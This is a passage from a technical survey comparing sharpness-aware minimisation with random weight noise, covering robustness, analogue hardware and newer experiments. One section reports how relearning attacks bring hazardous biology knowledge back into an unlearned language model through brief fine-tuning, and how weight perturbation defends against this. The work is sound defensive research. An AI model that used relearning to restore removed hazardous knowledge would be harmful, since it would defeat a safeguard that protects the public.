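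These results are hard to reconcile with Stutz and colleagues' finding that robustness correlates more strongly with average-case flatness than with worst-case flatness. One possible explanation is that the flatness measure that best predicts robustness is not necessarily the best training objective. A small worst-case perturbation can lower both the average and the largest curvature, while random noise strong enough to do the same disrupts training.

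The comparison does not rule out a benefit from random noise in other forms. It covers only one network and one dataset, and it omits the refinements that helped in ordinary training, such as noise that grows during training or a mixture of noisy and clean losses.

### Unlearning in language models

Developers use unlearning to remove specific knowledge, such as hazardous biology, from a trained language model while preserving its other abilities. The knowledge often returns after brief fine-tuning on a few of the removed examples, an effect called relearning. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) treat relearning as an attack on the weights and defend against it by perturbing the weights during training.

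Their starting point is a weighted sum of two losses. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model no longer reproduces the unwanted data, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when it still does well on other text. SAM changes only the first:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|v\|\le\rho} \ell_f(\theta+v) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

Weight smoothing replaces the maximum with an average over Gaussian noise. Fan and colleagues estimated this average from three samples, so each update needs three gradients of the forget loss, compared with two for SAM and one without perturbation.

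The defence was tested on Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion weights, using an unlearning method called negative preference optimisation. The unlearning score is 1 minus the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, so higher is better. Guessing at random among the four answers would give about 0.75. General accuracy is measured on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

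| Training | General accuracy | Score before relearning | 20 examples, one epoch | 40 examples, one epoch | 60 examples, one epoch | 20 examples, three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Random smoothing | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| SAM | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Weight averaging | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

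Both kinds of perturbation helped in every setting but reduced general accuracy by two or three points. SAM had its clearest advantage after three epochs on the same 20 examples, scoring 0.59 to random smoothing's 0.42. With 40 examples and one epoch, the two methods tied. Weight averaging did about as well as random smoothing overall and did not reduce general accuracy.

It makes sense that SAM does better here, because relearning changes the weights in a harmful direction, and random noise in a space of 7 billion dimensions is almost perpendicular to any such direction. This argument does not apply to adversarial inputs, which do not change the weights. Fan and colleagues still found that both perturbation methods preserved the unlearning score against adversarial prompts, while the model trained without smoothing lost much of it.

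SAM helped some unlearning methods more than others. For a method that changes only three of the model's 32 layers, SAM raised the score after relearning on 20 examples from 0.39 to just 0.42. Fan and colleagues suggest that this method is vulnerable because relearning can change all the layers.

The perturbation size also matters. In a separate test on forgetting text from the Harry Potter books, a radius of $\rho=0.001$ gave little or no protection. Raising it to $\rho=0.01$ reduced verbatim recall after relearning from 67.5 to 58.4 without harming the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. At $\rho=0.1$, recall fell further to 53.0, but the score for retained knowledge dropped from 34.7 to 23.9.

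### Networks whose weights are noisy in use

For ordinary image classifiers on analogue hardware, which stores weights imprecisely, Jacobson and colleagues prove a bound that applies when the training noise $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is larger than the noise in use, $\sigma_{\text{test}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma_{\text{test}}}\big[L_{\text{test}}(\theta+z)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\sigma_{\text{train}}}\big[L(\theta+z)\big] + h\!\left(\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}\right).$$

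The function $h$ is increasing, so more training noise lowers the last term but raises the training loss. The bound can therefore be tightest when the training noise exceeds the noise in use. The proof covers small noise levels and assumes that noise raises the test loss.

The experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with noise scaled to the weights in each filter. The table shows test accuracy in per cent at several levels of test noise.

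| Training | No noise | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 77.2 | 72.0 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| Random noise, $\sigma=0.05$ | 78.7 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 70.4 | 56.6 |
| Random noise, $\sigma=0.08$ | 77.1 | 76.2 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 61.4 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.2$ | 81.2 | 78.7 | 75.3 | 64.4 | 53.6 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.3$ | 80.3 | 79.1 | 76.8 | 66.5 | 52.9 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.8$ | 72.3 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 50.9 | 19.0 |

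Training with noise above the test level helped mainly when the test noise was large. At a test level of 0.07, accuracy was 59.4% with matching training noise and 61.4% with $\sigma=0.08$. At 0.02, the best training noise beat the matching level by only 0.01 points. On a second dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, training with $\sigma=0.08$ led to the highest noisy training loss but the best noisy test accuracy, so the benefit there came from better generalisation rather than better optimisation.

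Training with SAM did better than training with random noise when test noise was 0.03 or lower, but worse when it was 0.05 or higher. Simulations of two types of analogue memory showed the same pattern. SAM did better on the more precise type (80.3% versus 79.0%), and random noise did better on the less precise type (74.0% versus 68.4%).

Jacobson and colleagues attribute SAM's failure at a large perturbation radius $\rho$ to vanishing gradients. A strong worst-case perturbation quickly pushes the network into a flat region, where gradients are small and training stalls before the loss is low. Large random noise has the same effect, but more weakly. Increasing the perturbation gradually allowed SAM to use a radius of 1.0 instead of 0.3.

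The column without test noise is the relevant one for a network that faces adversarial inputs, since its weights stay exact. In that column, random noise lowered accuracy at every level tested, from 79.3% to 77.1% at $\sigma=0.08$, while moderate SAM raised it. Random noise can also raise clean accuracy. On the same architecture and dataset, Li and colleagues increased it from 78.1% to 80.2% with noise that was scaled differently and whose level grew during training.

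Stalled training is probably also a problem for robust losses, which are harder to fit. Wu and colleagues saw robust accuracy on the training set fall when either random or worst-case perturbations were too large. The bound could also apply to a robust loss. With $\sigma_{\text{test}}=0$ it would cover the network in use, but only if noise raises that network's robust test loss.

Large random noise during training also prevented a late decline that resembles robust overfitting. With ordinary training and SAM, accuracy under test noise peaked and then fell, but with large training noise it levelled off. This is encouraging, but the network was trained on the same kind of noise used in the test, and robustness to changed inputs may not show the same pattern.

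### Adding noise before a worst-case step

Random SAM, or R-SAM, by Liu, Mai and colleagues (2022), in *Random Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, combines the two approaches. It first adds Gaussian noise $z$ to the weights and computes the gradient $g$ there. It then perturbs the clean weights by

$$v = \rho\,\frac{z+\lambda g}{\|z+\lambda g\|},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between noise and gradient, and uses the gradient at $\theta+v$ for the update. This takes two gradients, the same as SAM.

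R-SAM adds noise to the weights first because SAM's linear approximation becomes poor when the gradient changes direction within the distance $\rho$. Liu, Mai and colleagues found that the gradient kept its direction better along a step that started from noisy weights. They attribute this to a theorem that Gaussian smoothing lowers the smoothness constant. But the theorem applies to the loss averaged over all noise vectors, and R-SAM uses only one per step. Shifting the loss by a single fixed vector moves its kinks without removing them. A likelier explanation is that the noise moves the weights away from the minimum, where the gradient's direction is steadier.

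The method did improve accuracy. The table compares it on CIFAR-100 with the random-noise method of Bisla and colleagues, in per cent.

| Network | Ordinary training with momentum | Random noise | SAM | R-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.9 | 80.2 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| WRN-28-10 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 84.6 | 85.2 |

On ImageNet, a vision transformer reached 80.7% accuracy with R-SAM, compared with 79.8% with SAM. These results are all for ordinary losses. In adversarial training with a ten-step attack, the same combination would take 12 passes if the attack ran once on the noisy weights and both gradients used the adversarial examples it produced.

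### Newer comparisons at equal and unequal lengths

Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, replaced SAM's perturbation with one of the same length in a random direction. They also tried Gaussian perturbations of much greater length. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. The figures are percentages averaged over the last 50 epochs.

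| Training | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 99.0 | 76.7 |
| SAM | Yes | 100.0 | 80.5 |
| SAM with a random direction | Yes | 99.0 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary | No | 100.0 | 78.1 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.0625$ | No | 98.5 | 79.5 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.075$ | No | 95.7 | 80.1 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.0875$ | No | 89.8 | 79.6 |

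A random weight perturbation of the same length as SAM's had no benefit, as the quadratic calculation predicts. Longer random perturbations almost matched SAM's validation accuracy but made the training data harder to fit. Although the final accuracies were close, SAM gained 3.8 points over ordinary training with the same weight decay, whereas the best noise level gained 2.0 points over its own baseline.

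SAM's direction seems to help only when it matches the current weights and data. Han and colleagues recorded the mean and spread of SAM's perturbations in one run and used them to generate perturbations in another, which improved validation accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Li and colleagues found that using one minibatch to choose the perturbation and another to compute the update reduced SAM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 80.5% to 78.3%, only slightly above the 78.1% from ordinary training.

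Random noise does not depend on the data in this way, so more of the computation can run in parallel. For example, with Li and colleagues' mixture of noisy and clean losses, two machines can compute the two gradients at the same time. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, ordinary training reached 76.6% accuracy, plain random noise 76.8%, SAM 77.2% and the mixture 77.8%, though the mixture's second minibatch may have helped.

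In the same experiments on CIFAR-10, networks trained with plain noise looked flatter than those trained with SAM when the loss was plotted along random directions. Yet the noise-trained networks had much higher largest Hessian eigenvalues and generalised worse. Such plots mostly reflect average curvature and can miss a few steep directions.

But random noise can also lower the largest curvature, or sharpness. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) reports lower sharpness and better test accuracy with Gaussian weight noise than with plain gradient descent on SVHN. Sharpness fell further with larger noise and with fewer noise samples per step. Drawing more samples brings training closer to exact descent on the smoothed loss, so some of the flattening must come from the randomness of the gradient estimate.
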